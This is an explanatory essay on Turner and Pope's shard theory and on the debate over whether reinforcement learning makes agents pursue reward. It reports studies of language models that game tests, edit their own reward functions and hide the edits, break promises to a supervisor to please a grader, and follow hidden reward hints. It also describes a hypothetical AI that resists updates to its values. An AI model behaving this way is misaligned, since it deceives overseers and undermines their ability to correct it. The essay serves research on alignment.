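# The shard theory of human values and Turner and Pope's research program, 2022 to 2023

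## What reward does to a trained agent

Shard theory is a research program in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed it in 2022 and 2023, mainly in essays on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Turner wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning (RL) at Oregon State University, where Pope was also a doctoral student. In RL, training makes behavior that earns a numerical reward more likely. The program grew out of a dispute about what that reward does to a learner.

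RL produces a policy, the network that chooses actions. In policy-gradient methods, a family that includes the algorithms REINFORCE and PPO, the policy attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and the training algorithm shifts the network's weights θ along the gradient

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R(τ) ].

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and R(τ) is the total reward for the attempt. Actions from a high-reward attempt become more probable in similar situations. A language model is trained with reward only after pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing.

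Turner's earlier work concerned optimal policies, which collect as much reward as the environment allows. From 2019 on, he proved theorems that such policies tend to seek power. In many environments, if the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among outcomes, at least half of the shuffled versions favor the action that keeps more options open. The theorems don't show whether training ever finds an optimal policy. In early 2022, Turner began to study what training produces, and he came to see the focus on optimality as a "red herring" left over from small problems that a computer can solve exactly.

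### The argument of July 2022

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) credited the idea to many conversations with Pope. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Because this definition concerns only the agent's choices, an agent could meet it without representing reward internally.

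Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which sets off credit assignment, the part of learning that determines which earlier computations or actions the reward strengthens. These might include the thought that seeing friends would be fun, the knowledge that the shop is close, and the motor routine that lifts a slice to the mouth. Reward does not create the thought "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", but if the person already had that thought, credit assignment can strengthen it, and someone who often thinks that way may well come to care about reward for its own sake.

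The same reasoning applies to an AI whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Turner called reward the "cognition-updater" here because the word "reward" suggests pleasure. Suppose the AI learns that it could trigger an update by pressing the button itself. Turner saw no reason for it to do so, since its training has strengthened routines for spotting and grabbing trash, and a press would only make it more likely to press again. Pope remarked that the AI might still want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values, though that would be power-seeking.

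Some theorems in textbook RL seem to contradict this, because they show a learner converging to the reward-maximizing policy. Value iteration, for instance, estimates a value for every state and repeatedly passes the value of rewarding states back to their neighbors. After enough rounds, the agent will travel to the far side of the world for a drug that carries a huge reward. Turner answered that real learners do not meet the conditions of such theorems. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so no sensible agent explores that way, and it gets no updates from experiences it never has.

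Selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward. The subtler argument that it should is based on the fact that training keeps whatever scores well. Turner pointed out that evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce animals that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the reward comes only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then an agent that pursues red objects does exactly as well as one that pursues reward. The evolution case shows that the argument fails as a general rule, but not how often it fails in machine learning.

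Turner's position was more qualified than the title "Reward is not the optimization target" suggests. He expected capable agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward, and he guessed in a footnote that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He had not analyzed how pretraining would change the picture. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not plan ahead using an explicit model of the environment.

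The essay makes three claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that reward is not by definition a trained agent's goal. The update formula is enough to establish this, because R(τ) scales a change to the weights, and nothing in the formula requires the resulting network to represent R(τ) or have it as a goal. The second is that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals and work more like a schedule of reinforcement, which is partly a recommendation about how to talk. The third is a forecast that RL-trained systems will not mainly pursue the reward signal, and most of the argument since 2022 has been about this claim.

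### Objections

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human ratings, made the most serious objection in the comments. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy that chooses whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outscore one that tries to do the task. The two score equally well only if the developers work extraordinarily hard to make the reward signal perfect. Wherever the scoring contains a mistake, the reward-seeking policy scores higher, so gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, should drift toward it. He also thought the comparison to humans was weak, because much goes on in brains besides reinforcement learning.

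Turner replied that a better score is a reason why a policy should win, but doesn't explain how training would reach that policy. He added that an agent influences its own training data. For example, an agent that training has made fond of raspberries might face a maze with a far more rewarding blueberry at the end. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, it can stay out of the maze and prevent the update. Another commenter objected that an agent able to foresee the update could also foresee the larger reward, and would go and get it. Turner admitted that he could not say when an agent would avoid the maze.

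Christiano's argument is stronger on this point. The red-object argument depends on reward continuing to coincide with the things that accompany it, but in practice graders make mistakes on ordinary training tasks, not just in setups with a maze or a button. But his objection doesn't establish how often these mistakes would lead a network to form a general policy of pleasing the grader. The network could instead learn many local tricks that exploit the grader's flaws.

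Others doubted that Turner was saying anything new. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, had reached a similar view some years earlier and thought that fewer people had made the mistake than Turner supposed. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk had co-written the 2019 paper on learned optimization that brought the term "inner alignment" into use. They replied that the paper's whole account of deception already depends on seeing training as reinforcing existing computations. Turner agreed that they had understood the point but still thought that their habit of calling reward an "objective" misled readers.

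Gwern, an independent writer on AI, criticized the restriction to model-free methods in two exchanges in 2024. His simplest example has two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A plain network that takes no input learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps pulling left after the rewards are swapped. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can be trained with the same model-free algorithm and given the history of its rewards. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even though its weights are frozen. The training algorithm has no model of the environment, yet it has produced a policy that tracks reward. Gwern held that humans and language models are also model-based learners that optimize reward. He thought AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, clearly does so too, because its tree search converges on the true result of the game as the search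 grows. Turner disagreed about AlphaZero, arguing that most of its strength comes from a learned estimate of positions, which may track features that correlated with winning in the past.

The lever example shows that model-free training can yield reward-tracking policies. But the resulting policy is not a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the example has no task separate from the reward, so the agent cannot prefer the reward to the task or the task to the reward.

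### The reassessment of 2025 and the evidence since

By 2025, language models were hardcoding the answers to unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. People asked Turner whether this refuted his view, and in December 2025 he said it did not. The usual term, "reward hacking", covers two behaviors. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the literal wording of a task in an unintended way, as with the hardcoded tests. In reward optimization, it pursues the numerical signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner held that almost all the observed cases were specification gaming, which the 2022 essay had made no forecast about. He granted that it is hard to interpret a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a stereotype about AI, serving some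 other aim, or valuing reward in itself.

As evidence, Turner cited an experiment that Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained a model on a series of increasingly gameable tasks and then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function. Turner reported 8 edits in 33,000 trials. The published figure is more than five times as high, at 45 in 32,768, and in seven of those cases the model also covered up the edit. The rate is still only about one in 700, so the corrected figure gives little support to the opposite view.

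Turner withdrew one of his 2022 arguments, which held that a learner acquires its main values early, before it knows about reward, just as people come to love their friends long before they hear of dopamine. A language model has already read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before RL begins. By Turner's own account of reinforcement, training can then strengthen thoughts about reward. He also suspected that pretrained models learn the stereotype of the reward-seeking AI and may act it out. He therefore judged reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022.

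He nonetheless predicted that it would not arise spontaneously, and specified what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show an RL-trained system choosing to get more reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting more reward, in over 70 percent of cases and across varied tasks. The behavior would have to come from standard RL, without instructions or demonstrations that teach it. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. To rule out imitation of stories about bad AI, his second prediction also requires that the result hold in a model that never read about AI, survive the removal of such stereotypes, or come with a credible analysis tracing it to RL alone.

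The closest result so far comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards some feature while another party, such as the company's leadership, wants the opposite, and the researchers reversed these roles for the other copy. The difference in behavior between the copies shows whose wishes the model follows. To check the method, they trained models to please one known party, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right party each time.

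They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during RL for capability, before any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but the task later turns out to require it. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. The grader's influence on coding style also grew over training, while the model's behavior in conflicts between other parties changed little.

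These results do not meet Turner's conditions. Breaking the promise completes the task, so the test does not set reward against task completion, and nobody saw the model alter its reward. Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether a model seeks the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else. The distinction between gaming reward and seeking it still matters. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, notes that a model may skip hard tests out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about reward. A reward-seeker may also behave impeccably.

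In a companion experiment, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026), the user asks for one kind of number while a line of metadata contains a hint that another kind earns the reward. The model o3 followed the hint more often late in its capability training than it had earlier. It followed the hint even when it had to use reasoning to decode it from an obscure programming language, and sometimes even when the prompt warned that a human would review such answers. It ignored the hint when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss". The released o3, after safety training, followed the hint less. In this experiment the model gave up the task for the reward, which is the choice in Turner's 2022 definition. His 2025 terms also require interference with the signal. The forecast still holds under those terms, but it now looks much less safe than it did under the 2022 wording,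 which requires only a reliable preference.

It is less clear why the tendency should grow with training. *Physics of RL* (2026) gives a toy mathematical model in which an agent can approach each task either by reasoning about reward or by using a skill specific to that task. Success strengthens whichever approach the agent used, and some of the improvement carries over to similar tasks. If reasoning about reward starts with an advantage and carries over at least as well as the local skills do, then with enough variety of tasks it becomes the dominant approach, even if the agent rarely used it at first. Turner raised this possibility in 2022, suggesting that a broad curriculum might strengthen reward-based thinking through many kinds of task but each local skill through only one. The toy model assumes both the advantage and the carry-over, and no experiment has yet measured either. *toy models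 of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) instead emphasizes the starting point. In its account, training further strengthens the strategies that a model happens to try first, so pretraining can determine what RL ends up reinforcing. This is consistent with both Turner's picture of reinforcement and the argument he withdrew.

### Graders, and the split between outer and inner alignment

In 2022 Turner took the essay as a reason to stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximize. That November he used the same point to criticize a design he called grader-optimization, in which an agent searches for plans that some evaluator, such as a learned model of a human judge, will rate highly. The evaluator's rating of a plan p can be written as r(p) = v(p) + e(p), where v(p) is the plan's real worth and e(p) is the evaluator's error. The top-rated plan among a handful of ordinary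 ones is probably good, but the top-rated plan among billions is likely to be one where e(p) is enormous, perhaps because the plan would manipulate the judge. The harder the agent searches, the more reliably it finds the evaluator's worst mistakes. Turner compared a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing what his mother would judge to be hard work. Only the second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her.

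The best reply is that every agent that compares plans relies on its own estimate of their worth, which also contains errors. The child who values hard work can deceive himself. Turner answered that such a child thinks up a few plans with hard work in mind, rather than searching for plans he would overrate, and has a reason to drop a line of thought if he suspects it would mislead him. This seems right for agents that search modestly, but it gets weaker as the search widens, whatever the agent cares about. Scoring a model's attempts during training also does not by itself make the model a grader-optimizer. Whether training pushes it that way is an empirical question, and the late o3 versions had evidently moved some distance in that direction.

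In December 2022 Turner extended the criticism to a common division of the alignment problem. Outer alignment means finding a training objective that would be safe for a system to pursue, and inner alignment means getting the trained system to adopt it. In his view this division turns one hard problem into two harder ones. Outer alignment requires a score that stays correct under unlimited search, which amounts to an evaluator without exploitable errors. Inner alignment requires training to copy that score into the network as its goal, although reward does not ordinarily work that way. Turner argued that a developer needs only rewards that happen to produce good values, and that these rewards need not define or even resemble those values.

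Ngo had already given the strongest answer in July, when he responded to the remark that the only question is how to grow good cognition inside the agent. He wrote that this may be true in principle, but that improving the reward function step by step is a very good way to move a system toward the desired cognition, and that developers have few other ways to do it. On this view, outer alignment work is still valuable even if no system ever adopts the objective as its goal. Turner replied that he did not know which rewards produce which kinds of thinking, the question he and Pope were trying to answer with shard theory, and so had relatively little idea how to improve a reward function in this way.

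## Shards and how values are said to form

Pope and Turner looked for the link between rewards and values in the human brain. They believed that a fairly simple reward system is largely responsible for people growing up to care about friends, fairness and apple juice. Daniel Filan, host of the AI risk podcast AXRP, introduced shard theory in a 2023 episode with Pope as a view that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. David Udell, in *Shard Theory* (2022), an early overview from the group of researchers and trainees around Turner, described the aim as explaining how a learner's reinforcement schedule relates to the values it ends up with. Pope and Turner published their main statement, *The shard theory of human values*, in September 2022.

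### Three assumptions about the brain

Turner and Pope began with three assumptions that they considered fairly mainstream. One is that the cortex starts out locally random, meaning that genes lay down its large-scale plan but learning has to set most of the connections between nearby neurons. For evidence they relied on Steve Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety. He argues that the cortex is structured similarly across regions, as one would expect if the same learning algorithm ran throughout, and that a region can take on a new function when it loses its usual input. As weaker evidence, Turner and Pope added that human babies take years to become independent, which would be odd if genes had wired up most of the cortex in advance.

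In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner had already concluded from this assumption that genes supply relatively simple machinery, and that values about learned concepts must come from learning. A trained network may contain a concept of a tree, but nobody can tell beforehand which neurons will hold it. Similarly, the genome cannot build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear, because the concept of death has no fixed location until the person learns it. It also cannot build one that detects whether you think someone has higher status than you. But cells in the retina sit in predictable places, so genes could connect a cute-face detector to them and have it trigger reward.

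One commenter objected that genes can use more than raw sensation. Hormones and other signals from inside the body already carry the results of complex computation, and genes could use them to steer a person toward sex or love of family. This objection doesn't refute the argument about death and status, but it expands the set of things that genes can target without learned concepts.

Pope and Turner also assumed that the brain does self-supervised learning, meaning that it predicts what it will experience or think next and corrects itself when it is wrong. A language model does something similar in pretraining. For this assumption, they drew on research into predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain's main activity is reducing prediction errors, and on Jeff Hawkins's book *On Intelligence*.

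Pope and Turner's remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning (RL), with rewards from hardwired circuits in the brainstem and midbrain, though they took no position on which RL algorithm it uses. The evidence for some form of RL is strong. Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward exceeds expectation and less when it falls short, much like the error signal in a standard class of RL algorithms. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) recounts an older experiment in which rats could press a lever to stimulate part of their own reward system. They pressed it until they were exhausted and ignored food even when starving.

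On this account, prediction builds the world model, a learner's internal picture of its surroundings, and reward builds values. But a cortex that learns from scratch could still receive elaborate training signals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals and rewards. It also raises the possibility that evolution built specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex. Pope and Turner's claim that the reward circuitry is crude therefore needs separate support. They admitted one large gap in the claim. A person who sends a drunken text message and later feels embarrassed seems to receive a penalty, but genes cannot have anticipated text messages, and Pope and Turner did not know how the penalty arises.

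### From a reflex to a value

Turner and Pope's worked example begins with a hardwired circuit that gives reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. The baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sips from it. Credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to the sip, so she becomes more likely to reach for juice in similar situations. At this stage she has no world model and can learn only reflexes, such as moving an arm toward a pouch in the center of her view, so juice behind her does not affect what she does.

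Meanwhile, predictive learning gives her a rough model of the room. One day the model represents juice as behind her, and she happens to turn around. The pouch comes into view, the old reflex fires, and she drinks. The reward now strengthens the turn as well as the grab, specifically for situations in which she believes juice is behind her. After many such episodes, a concept in her world model can set off the behavior when no juice is in sight.

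Planning develops through the same process. The baby has already learned to predict what her movements will do, so reward can strengthen a rule such as "make the movement that would bring a juice pouch into view". Other rewards build other values at the same time, and these values can conflict. A baby who turns toward the juice, then toward a friendly adult, then back toward the juice gets neither, so learning favors settling on one plan. Pope and Turner described how the baby settles on a plan as a kind of bidding among values.

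As in the pizza example, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the action. The baby's decision drew on her concept of a juice pouch, not on any thought of a reward circuit, so she comes to value juice. An adult who likes juice might later consider having an electrode placed in that circuit. The adult's world model predicts drinking less juice afterward, so the learned attachment to juice counts against the operation. Pope and Turner thought that even professed hedonists care about much besides pleasure.

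The lever-pressing rats fit the account fairly well, though they may look like a counterexample. Each rat had pressed the lever and then received the stimulation, so credit assignment could strengthen pressing. The theory implies that an animal without that experience has no urge to press the lever, but can still get hooked once it tries.

In shard theory, a *value* is a contextual influence on decision-making, so the pull a hungry person feels when walking past a donut counts as one. A *shard* is the set of contextually activated computations that grew out of similar past reinforcement events. The juice shard, for instance, consists of all the influences toward juice that the sugar reward built up. "Context" means the inputs a circuit receives from the rest of the brain, so a memory of juice can activate the juice shard as well as the sight of it. A *subshard* is a contextually activated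 component of a shard, such as the reflex to grab a pouch in view. A shard *bids* for a plan by firing in a way that would, in the past, have raised the chance of carrying out plans of that kind.

Most shards lack the separate world model and mental workspace that a full subagent would have, and Pope and Turner thought most of them were optimizers only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium is. Shards push for or against options with a strength that depends on context, whereas a utility function scores every outcome on a scale that stays the same in all situations. Shards differ from bare reflexes in degree. The simplest subshards are reflexes, but a mature shard draws on the person's world model and planner, and can lead the person to do something new to get what the shard favors.

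One reader noticed a close parallel in the lamprey, a parasitic fish that Stephan Guyenet discusses in *The Hungry Brain*. Separate regions of the lamprey's brain specialize in behaviors such as tracking prey or fleeing, and each sends a signal to a structure called the striatum. The striatum's circuitry blocks every behavior by default and releases the one with the strongest signal. This makes competition among decision influences biologically plausible, but it doesn't show that reward creates the competing influences or that they compete over plans as well as movements.

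### Explaining human behavior

Pope and Turner applied the theory to several familiar puzzles, including one from the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same sum to save a child far away. They suppose that genes supply a crude smile detector that triggers reward. Adults would then be reinforced for comforting children and keeping them safe, almost always face to face. The resulting shard would activate most strongly in similar situations, so a visible child would move people more than a report of a distant one.

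This explanation is simple, but it came after the fact, and it competes with the evolutionary account in which people are partial to those nearby because their ancestors lived in small groups. The two accounts could make different predictions about people with unusual histories. If shard theory is right, someone who has mostly helped others from a distance should show less of this partiality.

Another puzzle concerns money. Many people prefer $500 today to $505 tomorrow, but also prefer $505 in 366 days to $500 in 365 days. In the standard economic model, a person discounts each day of delay by a fixed factor δ. Choosing the $500 today means that

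u(500) > δ · u(505),

where u is the value that the person places on a sum of money. A year ahead, the person compares δ³⁶⁵ · u(500) with δ³⁶⁶ · u(505). This is the same inequality with both sides multiplied by δ³⁶⁵, so the preference should not reverse. Pope and Turner suggested that immediate and distant opportunities activate different shards. They admitted that they had no satisfying story about why this should be so, and without one the explanation mostly restates the puzzle.

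Turner and Pope's example of the shopper who avoids the candy aisle works better. An agent with one fixed set of preferences would either buy candy or not, and would have no reason to fear walking past it. But if candy influences a person most when it is in sight, avoiding the aisle best serves that person's longer-term aims.

Pope and Turner proposed two causes for the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because one has already invested in it. The shards active at any moment probably favor the current course of action, and concrete benefits activate shards more strongly than imagined ones. Neither cause is specific to people, so experiments on other animals can also test the explanation. Pope and Turner conceded that a sunk-cost result in pigeons counts against their explanation.

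To show that shard theory, though flexible, cannot explain just anything, Turner and Pope made up a claim that people become timid around tall sunflowers and are then easier to sell things to. They could think of no history of reinforcement that would produce such a shard, so the theory implies that the effect does not exist. The example is weak evidence of rigor, since nobody has a reason to believe in the effect anyway. When a reader asked about tests, Turner and Pope acknowledged that suitable histories could produce many different arrangements of shards, so the theory does not exclude wide ranges of values or actions. They thought the theory was easiest to refute through its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain does not do reinforcement learning.

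### Heritability and human learning

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, challenged those assumptions in October 2022. Twin studies in behavior genetics find that many human values, including political and religious ones, are heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for a substantial share of the variation among people in a population. Miller argued that this contradicts shard theory, which he saw as a relatively blank-slate view of where values come from.

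Byrnes answered that learning from scratch is compatible with much innate structure. For example, an image-recognition network has a built-in layout that suits images, yet its weights start random. He added that innate rewards can change as the body develops, as when sex drive rises at puberty. Turner told another reader, who had raised heritability, that mathematical ability appears to be heritable, but evolution is unlikely to have written mathematics into the genome. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn or how their neurons first connect, and the same could be true of values.

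These replies rebut the inference that heritable traits must be hardwired. But they make the theory less informative, because it now allows genes to influence values by many indirect routes without predicting which. Twin studies also generally find that the family siblings share accounts for little of the variation in adult personality. A theory built on reinforcement history would have to explain why so much common experience has so little effect. Turner agreed that a lot depends on the local randomness of the cortex. If that assumption failed, he would give less weight to the whole analysis and wonder what other complicated solutions evolution had found.

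Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, restated the program as nine theses in December 2022. Several summarize the ideas above: shards are a good model of agents, they mostly concern things in the world model, they bid in ways that RL has shaped, and the reward function is a poor guide to what an agent pursues. Others go further, claiming that more agentic shards will take power from the rest, and that values depend heavily on the order of experiences and little on the learner's architecture. They also claim that developers can reliably shape an agent's final values through its rewards, and need not worry about goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training. The last thesis is that the theory describes humans well. Two of the theses are in tension, because the more values depend on the order of experiences, the harder they are to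 shape reliably.

Chan's own main doubt was close to Christiano's objection that training favors reward-seeking policies. He added that as training covers more kinds of task, fewer features of the world will coincide perfectly with reward. Turner returned to his point about limited exploration, arguing that if a glitch in StarCraft awarded a million points for a precise sequence of 300 actions, a game-playing system would almost certainly never find it. He estimated a roughly 2 to 5 percent chance that agents would decide mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, and about a 60 percent chance that they would care about it at least somewhat.

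Chan said he could not vouch for the neuroscience and asked for expert views. ErisApprentice, then a student on an AI safety course, responded in June 2024 with a literature review comparing each thesis with published work in psychology and neuroscience. ErisApprentice found support for the theory's emphasis on context. In a 2016 study by Brian Anderson and colleagues, for example, people searched for circles of particular colors, some of which earned them money. The colors that had earned money later captured their attention automatically, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine.

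The review mainly criticizes shard theory for leaving out top-down control. A person may reach for a juice box out of habit, then stop after remembering that it belongs to a coworker. Brain-imaging research distinguishes the network that picks out striking stimuli from another that directs attention according to a person's goals. Shard theory does allow for some top-down control, since the shopper who avoids the candy aisle is also acting on a plan. But it explains little about when a plan will prevail, and ErisApprentice pointed to dieting and addiction as signs that plans often do not.

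Two of the review's other objections are more fundamental. The first is that people can acquire a conditioned desire without forming any concept of its object, which doesn't fit easily with shards that concern things in a world model. The second is that people take most of the concepts behind their long-term plans from imitation and from what others tell them. The juice example doesn't explain how a child comes to care about honesty mainly through stories. Pope and Turner could answer that approval from other people reinforces what a child has heard, but they would need to show that this reinforcement is the main reason the child comes to care. ErisApprentice also noted that a dog raised like a person would still have a dog's values. This counts against Chan's thesis about architecture more than against the original essay, because dogs may have different hardwired rewards.

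### Whether it is a new theory, or a theory at all

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, reviewed the essay for LessWrong's retrospective on 2022 posts. He thought that most of its claims were at least approximately true, and that it had drawn useful attention to the structure of human values. But he judged that almost none of the true claims were original, and that the new claims, such as the argument about the genome, were mostly confused. Earlier versions of the true claims existed in work on multi-agent models of the mind and on active inference, a theory in which the brain both predicts its inputs and acts to make its predictions come true. Kulveit's own *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* had already combined the two in a model of human motivation. He also complained that the new vocabulary made existing research harder to find and made it harder for outsiders to contribute.

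The record supports much of this. Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, told Chan that his own earlier essays had described parts of the mind that make competing bids, lie dormant most of the time, and often follow learned habits without planning. Chan agreed that he should have reviewed those essays before contrasting shards with subagents. The claims are no less true for not being new, and their overlap with earlier work means evidence from older fields can count for or against them.

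Ngo was harsher, writing that shard theory was not a theory or even a hypothesis, because it mostly restated a common default view of neural networks as sets of heuristics. In a version he thought more useful, simple heuristics might combine into larger, increasingly goal-directed parts, an idea he traced to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*. For instance, a person's various concerns for other people's welfare can merge into a thoroughgoing utilitarianism. Ngo argued that shard theory's advocates, by insisting that shards are merely collections of subshards, had skipped the most interesting question, how rational agents arise from shards.

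Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was more favorable but saw the same gap. The theory begins with shards that are little more than if-then rules and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. Alignment researchers already expected AI systems to start as crude bundles of heuristics and end as capable agents, without knowing what happens in between. Kokotajlo thought that shard theory repeated this mystery on a smaller scale, within a single agent.

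Turner told Ngo that he meant something richer than a set of shallow statistical rules. In his picture, heuristics interlock and build on one another until they amount to intelligence, and the theory is about how that happens during training. He said he had once written in some detail about how agents emerge, and had been working on pseudocode for how shards might plan and reflect, but he agreed that a substantial gap remained. The juice example covers the step from reflexes to simple planning, which is more than Kokotajlo's summary suggests, but it does not explain how a shard would come to represent its own interests or bargain over them.

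Turner also explained why he had not filled the gap. He had become stuck and burned out before getting beyond introductory material. Some readers told him that everyone already knew the ideas, or that they had invented the ideas themselves long ago, but these readers did not seem to him to understand them. He felt "gaslit" by this and thought he was failing to convey many of his intuitions. More theory had also come to seem less important while he had not yet confirmed his basic suspicion that real trained systems develop several shards for different situations. He decided to mostly stop posting and look for experimental results, beginning with a network trained to solve mazes.

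## Whether learned values would last in a more capable AI

Before turning to experiments, Turner tried in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (October 2022) to trace a learned value from a simple AI to one far more capable than people. He wrote it after someone remarked that he criticized the split between outer and inner alignment in much more detail than he considered alternatives to it.

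The goal in this story is an AI that makes lots of diamonds, which stand in for human values because they are much simpler. Turner counted the training as a success if the AI went on to make diamonds, even if it killed everyone. He did not aim for a pure diamond maximizer, which he thought extremely hard to get and unnatural for a learned mind.

### The diamond proposal

A large network first learns to predict data that features diamonds more than usual. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulation, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them. Turner expected this training to give the network a concept of diamond close to the human one.

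In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the robot gets a reward for approaching a diamond and a penalty for approaching a decoy, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object. Without the decoys, the reward would equally strengthen a tendency to approach shiny things. The decoys make the diamond concept the simplest way to separate good approaches from bad ones, so the updates should tie the robot's behavior to that concept. At this stage the robot knows nothing about its training, so it cannot behave well just to protect some other value from change. Turner then adds gambles, rewarding the robot for preferring a 50 percent chance of five diamonds to two for certain, which teaches it to favor the larger average.

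The tasks get harder, from simulated chess to real mazes, and each one ends at a diamond. The AI also develops shards for winning games, gaining power, pleasing people and, weakly, reward. But a diamond is present whenever the AI gets reward, so Turner expected the diamond shard to grow the most and become active in most situations. The AI keeps using its original diamond concept because decisions based on it keep earning reward.

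Reflection, an agent's reasoning about its own values, arises because the AI is still learning to predict what it will observe. A person who wants pretzels only when a bag is in sight will mispredict his own behavior unless he knows this about himself. The AI likewise learns which shards influence which of its decisions. Once it also understands its training, it can foresee that some updates would make it care less about diamonds. It avoids those updates because they would lead to fewer diamonds, which is bad by its current values. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner had given the same reason for the trash-collecting AI to leave its reward button alone. He imagined the diamond AI testing changes on an isolated copy of itself and returning to an earlier saved version if its values had shifted.

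The AI's shards can still interfere with each other. Suppose one part of the diamond shard makes the AI look at diamonds whenever some are nearby. The AI stops to look and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 others elsewhere. It could have satisfied both influences by collecting the 100 first and looking at the nearby ones afterward. Turner expected a reflective AI to notice such losses and rewrite itself to prevent them, merging its shards into one stable set of preferences that applies everywhere. He called this a values handshake. Only the shards active at the time take part, and in his story the diamond shard dominates them.

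Turner listed several open questions. One is what happens when an AI that thought it was a single robot discovers that it runs on a server farm, since its desire to be "near" diamonds may no longer make sense. He also admitted that an agent can foresee that its values will drift and give in anyway, as he sometimes had when he opened a web page that he expected to change him for the worse.

### Soares and Wentworth on the proposal

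Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the diamond problem originated, replied the same month. He first objected that rewards for approaching diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that walks toward diamonds. He argued that if the trainers added tasks that require thought, the rewards would also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner pointed out that his plan already included demanding tasks, and agreed that other goals would form. His story requires a powerful diamond shard, but other shards can exist too.

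Soares also expected that, instead of the intended goal, the AI would learn proxies such as an interest in glittering things, stones cut a certain way, or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why these would replace an interest in diamonds rather than accompany it. He agreed that the diamond shard might fail to form properly, and considered this one of the main ways the plan could go wrong, but he thought fairly simple changes to the training would probably fix it.

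Soares and Turner disagreed most deeply about what happens when an agent reflects on its values. Soares observed that people probably could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet they can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people or less about those nearby, depending on how they happen to reason. He added that the strongest feeling does not always prevail, since a person who loves mocking a rival group may, on reflection, side with a faint unease about it. Turner answered that an AI motivated mainly by diamonds would judge any proposed way of reconciling its values by the diamonds it would lead to, and would reject one that led to none. He thought the love of mockery loses because other strong values directly oppose it, whereas most shards would only compete with the diamond shard for materials,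 which they could divide.

This answer works if the diamond shard is in control when reflection begins. Another commenter doubted that it would be, because the machinery for reflection is tied more closely to planning, curiosity or power-seeking. On this view, a reflective mind may treat its urge for diamonds as a quirk to plan around, the way many people treat their urge for ice cream. Turner's plan helps by making the diamond shard active in most situations. But no stage of the plan rewards the AI for favoring diamonds while it is reflecting, and a commenter suggested adding such a stage.

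Finally, Soares objected that Turner had changed the problem. MIRI had asked for an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, even with unrealistic amounts of computing power, because a solution would teach researchers how to aim a mind at a target. Turner replied that he had never claimed to solve that problem and thought it was a poor one to choose. He compared his proposal to recommending deep learning for computer vision, which was good advice even though nobody who gave it knew what features the networks would learn.

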